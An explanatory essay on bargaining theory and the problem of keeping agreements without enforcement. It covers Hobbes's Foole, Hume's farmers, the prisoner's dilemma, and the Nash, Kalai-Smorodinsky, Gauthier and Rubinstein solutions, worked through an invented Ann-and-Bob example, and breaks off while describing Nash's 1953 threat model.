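# Cooperation without enforcement: bargaining and rational compliance

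## Why is keeping an agreement a separate problem from reaching one?

Two parties can often do better together than apart. Neighbours can share the work of a harvest, and states can both cut their armies. There is nearly always more than one way to divide the gain, so the parties have to agree on terms and then carry them out. If a court will enforce the agreement, carrying it out is mostly not a problem. Without a court or sovereign to enforce it, each party may do best if the other side keeps the agreement and it does not. Economists and mathematicians study the choice of terms in the theory of bargaining. Philosophers use "the compliance problem" for the question of whether a rational party would do its part after agreeing.

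### The Foole and the farmers

Thomas Hobbes presents the compliance problem through an opponent. In "Of Other Laws of Nature", the fifteenth chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), he states the rule that people should perform the covenants they make, then introduces "the Foole", who doubts it. The Foole accepts that covenants exist and that people call it injustice to break one. But he argues that it is rational for each person to look after his own good, so breaking a covenant cannot be against reason when it serves that good.

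Before answering the Foole, Hobbes sets aside the case where neither side has performed and nothing secures performance. He says mutual promises in that case are not covenants, and he does not object to someone who declines to go first. One case he does dispute is where the other party has already performed. The Foole's argument is strongest here, because the person deciding whether to perform already has the benefit and would only lose something by performing now.

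Hobbes replies to the Foole in two steps. First, an act that foreseeably tends to a man's own destruction is not reasonable, even if an accident he could not have expected makes it turn out well. Second, nobody can survive without confederates in a world without a common power. A man who breaks his covenant, and so declares that he thinks it reasonable to deceive those who help him, can get into a protective alliance only if its members make a mistake, and he cannot reasonably count on that. The argument is weak when nobody detects the breach, because the man has then declared nothing and can keep his opinions about covenants to himself. The Foole also had in mind prizes so large, such as a kingdom, that the winner need no longer fear anyone. Hobbes answers that a rebel cannot reasonably expect to succeed and that, if he does, he teaches others to do the same to him. This answer depends on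 the odds, which will differ from case to case.

David Hume considered the same exchange from the position of the party who must act first. In *Of the obligation of promises*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), he describes two farmers, one whose corn is ripe today and one whose corn will be ripe tomorrow. Both would profit if they worked together on the first field today and the second tomorrow. But neither has any kindness for the other, and each knows it. The farmer whose corn ripens later expects no help tomorrow if he helps today, so he stays at home. The other does the same the next day, and both lose their harvests. Neither farmer breaks his word. They fail to cooperate because the one who would have to help first expects the other to act like the Foole when his turn comes.

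Hume also explains why the difficulty is so common. Two people can swap objects in front of them at the same moment. They cannot do that with a house twenty leagues away, or ten bushels of corn not yet measured out, and least of all with labour, so one of them has to go first and wait for the other. His remedy is the promise, which he treats as a human invention. It is a form of words by which the speaker accepts "the penalty of never being trusted again" if he fails to keep it. For Hume, self-interest is the first reason to keep a promise, and moral feeling becomes a reason only later.

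### Payoffs, dominance and equilibrium

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, allows a more exact statement. Its payoffs are usually in units of utility, a number for how strongly a person prefers an outcome. John Nash, in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), set out how to get such numbers from choices between gambles. Suppose Mr Smith would like a Cadillac best and a Buick second, and give the Cadillac a utility of 10 and no car a utility of 0. If he is indifferent between a Buick for certain and a 60% chance of the Cadillac, the Buick has a utility of 6. In general, where A and B are outcomes and p is the probability of A,

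u(pA + (1 − p)B) = p·u(A) + (1 − p)·u(B).

The zero and unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, because if u describes a person's preferences, so does au + b for any positive a. A payoff of 6 for one person and 3 for another therefore does not show that the first is better off, let alone twice as well off.

The prisoner's dilemma, the most famous payoff table in the subject, dates from the same year. Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues recount in *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (1994) that A. W. Tucker, Nash's thesis adviser, was visiting Stanford in the spring of 1950 when a psychologist asked him to give a seminar. He made up the game for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) retells a later military version by the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit. Two soldiers man mortars at a mountain pass. If both stay, they stop the enemy but are almost surely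 injured. If both run, the enemy takes the pass and captures them. If only one runs, he escapes and the other dies. In each cell below, the first number is the first soldier's payoff.

| | Second soldier stays | Second soldier flees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **First soldier stays** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **First soldier flees** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the second soldier stays, the first gets 3 by running and 2 by staying. If the second runs, the first gets 1 by running and 0 by staying. Running is better for the first soldier whatever the second does, so it *dominates* staying. The same is true for the second soldier. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each party, in which no party can gain by changing only its own strategy. Nash pointed out in *Non-Cooperative Games* (1951) that no equilibrium can contain a dominated strategy, so this game has only one equilibrium, in which both soldiers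 run and each gets 1.

Both soldiers would have done better if they had both stayed, with a payoff of 2 each. An outcome is *Pareto-optimal* if nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse, so the equilibrium is not Pareto-optimal. The other three outcomes are, even the two in which one soldier dies so that the other can escape, because Pareto-optimality does not require fairness.

If the soldiers promise each other to stay but the promise doesn't change their payoffs, running still dominates. Letting them act in turn, like Hume's farmers, does not help. If the first soldier stays, the second gets 3 for running and 2 for staying, so he runs. The first foresees this, compares 0 for staying with 1 for running, and runs as well. He may be an honest man who would have kept his word to an honest partner. The philosopher Gregory Kavka called a breach *offensive* when the partner was still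 entitled to expect performance, and *defensive* when the partner no longer was. Suspecting that a partner will commit an offensive breach is enough to make someone commit a defensive one.

### Agreements that bind and agreements that do not

Nash split game theory along this line. In a *cooperative game* the players can make enforceable agreements. In a *non-cooperative game* they cannot, and any agreement they make has to be *self-enforcing*: each party must have reason to keep it, given what the others do, without anyone outside to compel it. John Harsanyi, who shared the 1994 Nobel prize with Nash and Reinhard Selten, counted this distinction among Nash's fundamental contributions in the seminar that Kuhn and colleagues gave that year. (The words mislead a little. People in a non-cooperative game may cooperate a great deal, provided that it suits each of them.)

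The bargaining problem is part of cooperative game theory. The *feasible set* contains all the pairs of payoffs that the parties could bring about by agreement. Since the parties can agree to choose between two deals by lottery, the set also includes every pair of payoffs on the straight line between those deals. The *disagreement point* is the pair of payoffs they get if they reach no agreement. A *bargaining solution* is a rule that picks one outcome based on the feasible set and the disagreement point. Nash's rule, the *Nash bargaining solution*, picks the outcome with the largest product of the two parties' gains over the disagreement point. It is a different idea from the Nash equilibrium.

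Nash's bargaining theory does not address what happens after the bargainers agree. In 1950, Nash wrote that the two bargainers, "being rational, would simply agree" to the outcome that each should expect, and he treated that outcome as the one they get. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) made this assumption explicit, describing an agreement on a joint plan "that should be assumed to be enforceable".

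In Nash's worked example from 1950, Bill has a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, and Jack has a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. They have no money, and each puts his own value on every object. Under the Nash bargaining solution, Bill hands over everything but the box and Jack everything but the hat, which leaves Bill 12 better off and Jack 5. But suppose the goods change hands at different times. By Nash's values, if Bill delivers and Jack then keeps everything, Jack ends up 9 ahead and Bill 8 behind. If Jack delivers and Bill does not, Bill ends up 20 ahead and Jack 4 behind. Each does better by keeping his goods whatever the other does, so carrying out the swap is a prisoner's dilemma, even though the swap solves the bargaining problem.

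Bill and Jack can swap face to face, so this hardly matters for them. But Nash also named trade between nations and negotiation between an employer and a union as bargaining problems, and carrying out those agreements can take months or years.

In his 1951 paper, Nash suggested connecting the two halves of the theory by treating the steps of a negotiation as moves in a larger non-cooperative game, whose equilibrium would then give the value of the cooperative one. Game theorists call this the Nash program, and Harsanyi credited it with part of the field's shift towards non-cooperative models in the 1970s. The program models how the parties reach an agreement, but it doesn't solve the Foole's problem, because in the 1953 paper the agreement is still one that somebody will enforce.

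Some agreements need no enforcement. *Game Theory and Ethics* describes two people who each claim a share of a bottle of wine. If their claims add up to no more than the whole bottle, each gets what she claims. Otherwise they fight, and both end up worse off than if they had no wine. Once they have agreed on half each, neither gains by claiming more, because that would start a fight. The same is true of any other division that uses up the bottle, such as two thirds and one third. The only difficulty is choosing the terms, whereas the two soldiers have obvious terms available but can't rely on each other to keep them.

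### Ann and Bob

Many agreements worth arguing about are hard both to reach and to keep, as in the following invented example.

Ann and Bob can agree on any pair of non-negative payoffs (u, v), with u for Ann and v for Bob, as long as u + 2v is at most 12 and v is at most 4. If they make no deal, they get (0, 0), the disagreement point. The feasible set is a quadrilateral with corners at (0, 0), (12, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 4). Its Pareto-optimal outcomes lie on the edge from (4, 4) to (12, 0), where each extra unit for Bob means two fewer for Ann. Bargaining theory is about which point on that edge they should choose.

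When they have chosen one, each can perform or break the deal:

| | Bob performs | Bob breaks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Ann performs** | u, v | −1, 4 |
| **Ann breaks** | 12, −1 | 0, 0 |

A party who breaks while the other performs walks off with the most that any deal could have given it, and the one who performed is out of pocket. (To keep the arithmetic short, the payoffs from a breach are the same whatever the terms were. In real dealings, what a party can grab usually depends on what the other has handed over.)

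If Ann and Bob both keep the deal (6, 3), Ann gets 6 and Bob gets 3. If only Ann breaks it, she gets 12, and if only Bob breaks it, he gets 4. If one breaks it, the other gets 0 by breaking it too and −1 by keeping it. Each does better by breaking the deal, whatever the other does, so they end at (0, 0), although both prefer (6, 3).

No terms that Ann and Bob could choose are self-enforcing if they deal only once, so the problem is not specific to the payoffs 6 and 3. Breaking the deal is Ann's dominant strategy whenever u is less than 12 and Bob's whenever v is less than 4, and both prefer the deal to nothing whenever u and v are above zero. Every deal that meets these conditions is a prisoner's dilemma, which covers the whole feasible set except its edges at u = 0, v = 0 and v = 4. Deals on the edges are not self-enforcing either. At (4, 4) Bob gains nothing from a breach, but he can see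 that Ann would get 12 instead of 4 by breaking the deal, so he will not perform and be left with −1. At (12, 0) Ann gains nothing from a breach, but Bob gets nothing from the deal and does better by breaking it.

The terms affect who is more tempted to break the agreement. At (6, 3), Ann would gain 6 by a successful breach and Bob would gain 1. At (10, 1), Ann would gain 2 and Bob would gain 3. The better a deal is for one party, the less that party has to gain by breaking it and the more the other has. So although keeping an agreement is a different problem from reaching one, bargainers without an enforcer can't safely settle the terms first and worry about performance later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* draws a similar lesson for the theory that moral norms get their force from mutual agreement: the need for compliance has to shape the parties' starting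 position and how they bargain.

### Three kinds of answer

*Game Theory and Ethics* sorts philosophers' arguments against the Foole into three kinds, according to the part of his reasoning they attack.

**The payoffs are misdescribed.** Plato held that injustice corrupts the soul and that a corrupt soul is the worst misfortune. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian moral philosopher, pointed to the pain that people feel at their own wrongdoing. If these harms are real, the payoffs in the table should include them. In the deal (6, 3), Bob will perform for a partner who has already performed if guilt at cheating her would lower his payoff by more than 1. For Ann, the reduction would have to be more than 6. Only one of them needs to feel enough guilt, provided that the other knows this and performs first. But someone has to show that the harms exist and are large enough, and the argument gives no reason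 to perform to a party who really does not mind cheating.

Hobbes and Hume both answer that dealings are repeated. The Foole looks at one exchange when he should also consider the later exchanges that his conduct today will open or close to him. If Bob takes his 4 now and nobody deals with him again, he has probably made a bad bargain. The argument works only if others can find out who cheated, can tell an offensive breach from a defensive one, and are willing to act on what they know. These conditions become harder to meet as a community grows. Even where they are met, honest dealing is only one of many patterns of conduct that can sustain themselves in repeated games.

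David Gauthier, in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), and Edward McClennen, in a 1990 book, argued that the theory of rational choice is wrong. They accepted that the payoffs might be as the Foole describes them, but denied that a rational agent must always take the action with the highest payoff at the moment of acting. Gauthier's rational agent, the *constrained maximiser*, is disposed to keep mutually beneficial agreements with others whom it expects to keep them too.

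Gauthier and McClennen's reply is more fundamental than the other two because it rejects the Foole's principle. Someone who appeals to guilt or reputation leaves the principle unchallenged and argues only that the Foole has the facts of his situation wrong. Critics have doubted that anyone can bind himself by a mere disposition, and that others could recognise the disposition if he did. *Game Theory and Ethics* judges this the least influential of the three approaches. But if the numbers in the table already include everything Ann and Bob care about, and nothing they do today will affect any later dealing, then appeals to guilt and reputation cannot answer the Foole, and his argument succeeds unless Gauthier or McClennen is right.

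## What terms would rational bargainers settle on?

Suppose for now that somebody will enforce whatever Ann and Bob agree on. They still have to choose a point on the edge between (4, 4) and (12, 0), where any gain for one is a loss for the other. Rational parties will refuse anything worse than no deal and will not leave gains unused, but a great many agreements meet both conditions. Many economists before Nash therefore considered the outcome indeterminate. Serrano (2004), in *Fifty Years of the Nash Program, 1953-2003*, names Francis Edgeworth and John Hicks among them.

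Nash ignored the haggling and instead listed properties that a reasonable bargaining solution should have. He treated them as axioms and proved that only one rule has them all.

### Nash's four axioms

1. *Pareto-optimality.* The solution is always a Pareto-optimal outcome, so no gains go unused.
2. *Symmetry.* If the bargaining problem looks the same when the parties change places, they get equal payoffs.
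3. *Invariance to the scale of utility.* If someone rewrites Ann's payoffs by multiplying them all by a positive number or adding a constant to them all, her payoff in the solution changes in the same way and Bob's does not change. The deal itself stays the same.
4. *Independence of irrelevant alternatives.* Suppose the parties lose some of their feasible outcomes but keep the disagreement point and the outcome that was the solution. Then that outcome is still the solution.

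The third axiom holds because the zero and unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, so changing them gives nobody a reason to act differently. Nash did not list it separately in 1950 because he built it into his account of utility. He took the symmetry axiom to express equal bargaining skill. Binmore (1988), in *Social Contract II*, notes that Nash later withdrew this reading, and a game theorist would now say that two perfectly rational bargainers cannot differ in skill.

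Independence is the axiom people argue about. Nash defended it with a thought experiment. If two people would settle on a certain bargain from a large set, they should be willing to agree beforehand to rule out some of the others. They should therefore settle on the same bargain from the smaller set that remains.

### Why only the product rule satisfies them

*The Two Person Bargaining Problem* (Narahari, 2012) sets out both halves of the proof in full. The easier half shows that the Nash bargaining solution satisfies the axioms. If one party could gain without the other losing, the product of their gains could be larger, so the outcome with the largest product is Pareto-optimal. Multiplying all of Bob's payoffs by 10 multiplies every product by 10, so the same outcome still has the largest. Adding a constant to his payoffs changes his disagreement payoff by the same amount, so his gains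 do not change. Removing other outcomes does not change which one has the largest product. For symmetry, suppose that (a, b) has the largest product in a symmetric feasible set. Then (b, a) has the same product. If a and b differed, an even lottery between the two outcomes would give each party (a + b)/2 and a larger product, so a and b must be equal.

It is harder to show that no other rule works. In Ann and Bob's case, the product uv on the edge where u = 12 − 2v is 12v − 2v², which is largest when v = 3 and u = 6. We can rescale the payoffs so that this outcome becomes (1, 1) by dividing Ann's by 6 and Bob's by 3. If we call the new payoffs x and y, the limit u + 2v ≤ 12 becomes x + y ≤ 2, and v ≤ 4 becomes y ≤ 4/3.

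After this rescaling, x + y never exceeds 2 in any bargaining problem. Suppose some feasible outcome (a, b) had a + b greater than 2. The parties could hold a lottery with a small chance t of (a, b) and otherwise (1, 1). The product of their expected payoffs would be

1 + t(a + b − 2) + t²(a − 1)(b − 1).

When t is small enough, the middle term outweighs the last one and the product is more than 1. But (1, 1) is the outcome with the largest product, so no such (a, b) can exist.

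Next consider the whole triangle of non-negative payoffs with x + y ≤ 2. It is symmetric, so any rule that obeys the first two axioms must pick (1, 1) from it. Ann and Bob's rescaled feasible set is this triangle with the top cut off, and (1, 1) is still in it. By independence the rule must pick (1, 1) here too. By scale invariance it must pick (6, 3) once the payoffs are back in their original units. The same argument works for every feasible set in which both parties can gain. (If some outcomes leave a party worse off than no deal, a symmetric rectangle large enough to enclose the set replaces the triangle.)

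Dropping symmetry has a limited effect. Binmore reports a 1979 theorem by Alvin Roth showing that, if both parties must do better than they would with no deal, scale invariance and independence alone leave only rules that maximise a weighted product, uᵃvᵇ, where a and b are positive numbers representing bargaining power. These conditions also imply Pareto-optimality, so it need not be assumed. The weighted product is largest at (8, 2) if Ann has twice Bob's power and at (4, 4) if Bob has twice hers.

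Under the Nash solution, two people with equal bargaining power can get unequal amounts of money. Narahari gives an example from the game theorist Roger Myerson in which two people can share 30 million rupees and get nothing if they disagree. If both value money in proportion to its amount, the Nash solution is 15 million each. If the second person is instead averse to risk, and his utility is the square root of the money he gets, the product of their utilities is y√(30 − y), where y is the first person's share in millions. This product is largest when y is 20, so the risk-averse person gets only 10 million. Anyone who meant the Nash solution as a standard of fairness would have to explain why he should get 5 million less for being averse to risk.

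### Two rivals

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, kept the first three axioms and replaced the fourth with *monotonicity*. Under this axiom, adding deals to the feasible set should not leave Ann with less if the most that Bob could get from any deal stays the same.

The Nash solution can violate this. Suppose Ann and Bob can at first reach only the four-sided region with corners (0, 0), (12, 0), (8, 2) and (0, 4). The Nash solution there is (8, 2), with a product of 16. Then the remaining outcomes of the standing example become available. Every earlier deal is still open, and for any given payoff to Bob, Ann can get at least as much as before. Yet the Nash solution moves to (6, 3), so Ann loses 2, and she might fairly object that better opportunities have made her worse off.

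Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule uses each party's *ideal payoff*, the most it could get while the other does no worse than with no deal. Ann's ideal payoff is 12 and Bob's is 4. The rule gives each party the same fraction of the gain from no deal to its ideal payoff, and makes that fraction as large as possible. For Ann and Bob this requires u/12 = v/4, so u = 3v. On the edge u + 2v = 12, that gives v = 2.4 and u = 7.2. In the smaller region the same rule gives about (6.86, 2.29), so both gain from the expansion.

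But the rule violates independence. Suppose that every deal that would give Ann more than 8 becomes unavailable. She and Bob can still choose (7.2, 2.4), but her ideal payoff has fallen from 12 to 8, so the equation is now u/8 = v/4 and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution moves to (6, 3). Ann gets 1.2 less because they lost deals they would not have chosen anyway. Whether that is a flaw depends on whether a higher ideal payoff entitles her to more. Serrano says, in a phrase of Nash's, that there is "no action at a distance" with independence, whereas even the most extreme deals affect the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

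In 1977, building on work by Howard Raiffa, Kalai proposed another rule, the *egalitarian solution*, which makes the parties' gains over the disagreement point equal and as large as possible. For Ann and Bob this is (4, 4). The rule satisfies independence and monotonicity, but not invariance to scale. If Ann and Bob measure his payoffs in units half the size, all his numbers double, and the deal with equal gains becomes (6, 6), which is (6, 3) in the old units. So the egalitarian solution makes sense only if there is some right way to compare a unit of Ann's utility with a unit of Bob's. It may also leave gains unused. If Bob could never get more than 3, the rule would give (3, 3), although Ann could have 6 without Bob getting any less.

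The move to (6, 3) under the new units illustrates a general result. Narahari proves that, for any problem in which both parties can gain, there are scales on which the Nash solution gives the parties equal gains and the largest possible total gain. For Ann and Bob, doubling his numbers gives those scales. The Nash solution can therefore look both egalitarian and utilitarian, but the scales come from the shape of the feasible set and have nothing to do with how much anyone's welfare matters. Binmore thinks the Nash solution has no merit as an ethical idea, because ethics has to compare people's utilities and the axioms rule out such comparisons. He treats it as a prediction of what self-interested people would agree to and judges it only by its accuracy.

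### Gauthier's minimax relative concession

Gauthier wanted a bargaining rule that fell between a prediction and an ethical standard. In *Morals by Agreement*, justice means keeping to terms that rational people would have accepted, so each party must have reason to accept the rule without already caring about fairness. In his account, each party first claims as much as it could get from the agreement without driving the others away. The claims are incompatible, so the parties then have to make concessions, and the rule has to specify how much each should concede.

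Gauthier measures a concession against what the party had at stake. If u₀ is a party's payoff with no deal and ū is its claim, its *relative concession* at an outcome that gives it u is

(ū − u) / (ū − u₀).

A party's relative concession is 0 if it gets everything it claimed and 1 if it gains nothing. Gauthier's rule, *minimax relative concession*, is to choose the outcome at which the largest relative concession any party makes is as small as possible. He thinks that a rational person will not concede more than he has to, and that nobody can reasonably demand a larger concession from someone else than the largest the rule requires.

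The table applies the formula to the three outcomes so far.

| Deal | Rule | Product of gains | Ann's relative concession | Bob's relative concession |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (6, 3) | Nash | 18 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| (7.2, 2.4) | Kalai-Smorodinsky | 17.28 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| (4, 4) | Egalitarian | 16 | 0.67 | 0 |

At (7.2, 2.4) Ann gives up 4.8 of a possible 12 and Bob gives up 1.6 of a possible 4, so each concedes 0.4 of the possible gain. Moving along the edge in either direction would raise one party's concession above 0.4, so (7.2, 2.4) is also the outcome of Gauthier's rule.

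With two parties the rules always agree. A party's relative concession is 1 minus the fraction of its ideal gain that it receives, so equal concessions mean equal fractions. Among Pareto-optimal outcomes, one party's concession rises as the other's falls, so the larger concession is smallest when the two are equal. Gauthier gave an example showing that the rules can differ for three or more parties, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Game Theory and Ethics*. To see how, suppose that Ann and Bob must divide one unit between them, and that Carol can have up to one unit however they divide it. Equal fractions would give each of the three half a unit and waste the other half that Carol could have had. Gauthier's rule also gives Ann and Bob half a unit each, but it lets Carol have her full unit.

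In 1930 the Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen compared concessions as ratios to predict which of two bargainers would give way next. Suppose Ann proposes (10, 1) and Bob proposes (4, 4). If Ann accepts Bob's proposal, she gets 4. If she insists on her own, she may get 10, but the talks may break down and leave her with nothing. She should insist as long as the probability of a breakdown is below (10 − 4)/10, or 0.6. For Bob the corresponding figure is (4 − 1)/4, or 0.75. Bob can tolerate more risk, so Zeuthen expects Ann to concede next.

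Gauthier's ratio has the same form as Zeuthen's. Zeuthen divides what a party would lose by accepting the other's offer by what it would lose in a breakdown. When the party's own offer is its full claim, this is the relative concession it would make by accepting. But Zeuthen recalculates the ratio after every concession, while Gauthier calculates it once, from the opening claims, and this is enough to produce different terms. In Zeuthen's account, it follows algebraically that the party whose proposal has the smaller product of gains always gives way. In the example above, Ann's proposal has a product of 10 and Bob's has 16, so Ann concedes first. If she moves to (7.5, 2.25), her product rises to about 16.9 and Bob concedes next. When the concessions are small, the proposals converge on the deal with the largest product, (6, 3). This is the Nash solution, and John Harsanyi pointed out in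 the 1950s that Zeuthen's process leads to it.

Binmore calls Zeuthen's principle obsolete because it assumes how bargainers behave, when game theory can work out what rational ones would do. His objection to Gauthier is more general. Gauthier was looking for principles of rational bargaining that would hold in any context, as the principle of maximising expected utility is supposed to. Binmore thinks there are none, because the bargaining problem has no determinate answer until someone specifies what the bargainers can do and in what order.

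### Getting the terms from a procedure

The Nash program is an attempt to supply that context by modeling the negotiation itself as a non-cooperative game. If the game's equilibrium payoffs match one of the bargaining solutions, that is a reason to expect the solution's terms wherever people negotiate in roughly the way the game describes.

Nash's own game of 1953 resembles the division of the bottle of wine. Both parties state a demand at the same moment, and if the demands are incompatible neither gets anything. Every division that uses up the whole is again an equilibrium, so the game does not select any terms. Nash therefore made the parties slightly unsure of how much there is to divide. Suppose that Ann demands x, Bob demands y, and G is the probability that the demands are compatible, which falls steeply as x + 2y passes 12. Ann chooses x to maximise xG, and Bob chooses y to maximise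 yG. Writing G′ for the rate at which G changes, the two conditions are

G + xG′ = 0 and G + 2yG′ = 0.

Together they require x = 2y. If the uncertainty is small, x + 2y has to be close to 12, so the demands are close to 6 and 3. Each party raises its demand until the extra payoff is no longer worth the extra risk of ending up with nothing, and both stop at the Nash solution.

Real bargainers can usually respond to an offer with a counteroffer, and so can the players in Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 game. Two players divide a sum of 1. The first proposes a division. The second either accepts, which ends the game, or refuses and makes a proposal in the next round. They take turns proposing until one accepts. Each round of delay multiplies the value of a payoff by d, a discount factor between 0 and 1.

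This game has many Nash equilibria, and some of them rest on threats that no rational player would carry out, such as a threat to refuse everything short of 0.9. Rubinstein excluded these by requiring *subgame perfection*: each player's strategy must still be the best reply from any point that the game could reach, including points that it never does reach. With payoffs equal to shares, the result is easy to derive. Let x be the share that a player keeps when it is that player's turn to propose. A responder who refuses becomes the proposer in the next round and gets x then, which is worth dx now. He will accept dx and nothing less. The proposer has no reason to offer more, so

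1 − x = dx, and therefore x = 1/(1 + d).

The first mover gets 1/(1 + d), the other gets d/(1 + d), and they agree at once.

This assumes that a proposer gets the same share in every equilibrium, which also needs a proof. Let M be the largest share that a proposer gets in any subgame-perfect equilibrium and m the smallest. A responder who refuses will get at least m in the next round, so he never accepts less than dm, and M is at most 1 − dm. He can get at most M in the next round, so he accepts anything above dM, and m is at least 1 − dM. Together, these two bounds imply that M − m is at most d(M − m). Since d is less than 1, M and m must be equal.

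Going first is an advantage, but it shrinks as the players become more patient or the rounds become shorter. The first mover gets two thirds if d is 0.5, about 53% if d is 0.9, and about 50.3% if d is 0.99. As d approaches 1, the division approaches an equal split, which is the Nash solution for this problem.

For Ann and Bob, the same reasoning shows why the limit is the Nash solution and not just an equal split. Suppose Ann proposes (u₁, v₁) and Bob proposes (u₂, v₂). Each proposal leaves the other person just willing to accept, so v₁ = dv₂ and u₂ = du₁. Then u₁v₁ and u₂v₂ both equal du₁v₂, so the two proposals have the same product of gains. If d is 0.9, Ann proposes about (6.32, 2.84) and Bob about (5.68, 3.16), each with a product of about 17.95. The product rises and then falls along the edge, so its peak must lie between the two proposals. As d approaches 1, the proposals converge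 on that peak, at (6, 3). Serrano credits the general result to Binmore, Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky.

The symmetry axiom corresponds here to equal patience. If the players have different discount factors, d₁ for the first mover and d₂ for the other, the first mover's share becomes (1 − d₂)/(1 − d₁d₂). If d₁ is 0.99 and d₂ is 0.98, that share is about 0.67. So a small difference in patience can create a gap between the players' shares of about a third of the total, even when offers come quickly. The bargaining power in Roth's theorem can represent such a difference in patience.

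Other procedures lead to other solutions. In Hervé Moulin's 1984 game, both players first bid a probability, and the higher bidder proposes a deal. If the other player refuses, he gets to make a take-it-or-leave-it offer with a probability equal to the winning bid, and otherwise there is no deal. Ann and Bob would both bid 0.6. Refusing is then worth 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 to Bob and 0.6 × 12 = 7.2 to Ann, so whoever proposes will offer the Kalai-Smorodinsky deal. Binmore does not think this puts the two solutions on an equal footing, and asks who organised such a game, where its referee came from and what makes the players obey its rules.

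He has a point about Moulin's game, but later literature makes the choice look less clear-cut. Serrano (2020), in *Sixty-Seven Years of the Nash Program*, finds that the Nash solution still attracts most of the new results, but also lists variants of familiar procedures that produce other solutions. In Fiaccadori's version of alternating offers, small costs of disagreement produce the Nash solution and large ones produce Kalai-Smorodinsky. In a model by Spinnewijn and Spinnewyn, the solution depends on whether the parties may revise their claims. Rubinstein's game has many subgame-perfect equilibria when there are more than two players and each has a veto. The evidence favours the Nash solution for two people who trade offers quickly and lose little by a short delay, but it is much weaker outside those conditions.

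By 1993, when he published the essay *Uniting Separate Persons*, Gauthier had given up minimax relative concession in favour of the Nash solution (he revised his theory again in 2013). The change aligned him with Binmore's side of the argument, which holds that a principle of rational bargaining must match what self-interested players would do in a plausible negotiation. Rubinstein's game is strong evidence for Nash's rule by that test, and Gauthier's earlier rule had no comparable support.

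### What people do in the laboratory

Binmore, Joseph Swierzbinski and colleagues tested the rival solutions experimentally in *Focal Points and Bargaining* (1993). Their subjects played a computer version of Nash's demand game, with a little uncertainty about which demands were compatible. They first practised against computer programs that steered each group towards one of four outcomes, the Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky, egalitarian or utilitarian. When the subjects then played one another, each group began near the outcome it had practised. With experience the groups moved towards equilibria of the game, though not all to the same one, and afterwards people tended to describe whatever their own group had settled on as fair.

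This is hard to reconcile with the view that one of the rules expresses a fixed human sense of fairness. It fits the Nash program better, since strategic pressure did move people away from terms that were not in equilibrium. But a group's history still affected which terms it settled on, and the simplest form of the theory leaves history out.

### The missing umpire

In that experiment, the computer paid out whatever the players' demands entitled them to. In Rubinstein's game, too, once a player accepts an offer, the game ends and both players receive their shares, so neither can take the other's contribution and withhold its own. Nash assumed this enforcement in 1953, when he wrote of needing "a sort of umpire who will enforce contracts or commitments" (quoted in Serrano).

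Serrano does not think that this sets bargaining theory apart, because even in the prisoner's dilemma something has to ensure that the players' moves lead to the payoffs in the table. He is right about the prisoner's dilemma, but the umpire in a bargaining game also prevents the players from breaking their word, which an umpire who only applies the table does not do.

Suppose Ann and Bob bargain by alternating offers, but nobody will enforce the offer they accept. If they deal only once, both will break any deal they make, so they end up where they would have been if they had refused every offer. Bob has no reason to hold out for 3.16 instead of 2.84 when he expects to receive neither. The derivation of (6, 3) no longer works, because it depended on each party comparing the current offer with a better one later, and now neither party expects any deal to be kept.

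The choice of rule still affects how hard the deal will be to keep. If Ann or Bob successfully broke it, they would gain exactly what they had conceded in the bargaining. Under the egalitarian solution, Ann could gain 8 and Bob nothing, a wider gap than under the Nash solution. Under minimax relative concession, each could gain the same share of what they could have got, 40%, but that is 4.8 for Ann and only 1.6 for Bob.

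## What counts as having no deal, and may threats count?

So far Ann and Bob have each got nothing if they failed to agree. Their terms depend heavily on that assumption. If the disagreement point is (a, b) instead of (0, 0), the Nash bargaining solution is the point on the edge u + 2v = 12 where (u − a)(v − b) is largest, which is

u = 6 + a/2 − b and v = 3 − a/4 + b/2,

provided that Bob's share stays between 0 and 4. Ann's share rises by half a unit for each unit by which her own fallback improves, and by a whole unit for each unit by which Bob's gets worse. She can therefore improve her terms by learning to do without Bob, or by making it harder for Bob to do without her.

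### Three candidates

Without an agreement, Ann and Bob might simply leave each other alone and stay at (0, 0). They might also fight. Suppose that each can raid the other's stores or burn them, with these effects, which add up if both act:

| Action | Effect on Ann | Effect on Bob |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ann raids | +1 | −3 |
| Ann burns | −1 | −5 |
| Bob raids | −2 | +1 |
| Bob burns | −7 | −1 |

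Raiding gives the raider more than the other two choices, whatever the other party does. Without an agreement or a binding threat, both will raid and end up at (−1, −2). This is the Nash equilibrium of their conflict, and theorists often use such an equilibrium as the disagreement point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* does so for the two soldiers at the mountain pass, neither of whom will accept less than the 1 he gets when both run. Burning also hurts the burner, so the only reason to do it is to carry out a threat. If both burn, they end up at (−8, −6).

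| If they fail to agree | Disagreement point | Nash terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each leaves the other alone | (0, 0) | (6, 3) |
| Each raids the other | (−1, −2) | (7.5, 2.25) |
| Each burns the other's stores | (−8, −6) | (8, 2) |

Bob's terms get worse at each step, even though Ann would lose 8 from burning and Bob only 6. On the edge where they bargain, giving Bob one more unit means giving Ann two fewer, so his loss of 6 has the same effect on the Nash solution as a loss of 12 for Ann.

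### Bargaining after threats

Nash took the disagreement point as given in 1950, but in 1953 he let the parties choose it. Sechiyama, in *On the Nash Solution*, divides the 1953 model into four stages. Each party first chooses a threat, then tells the other what it is. The last two stages are Nash's demand game, except that both parties must carry out their threats if their demands are incompatible.

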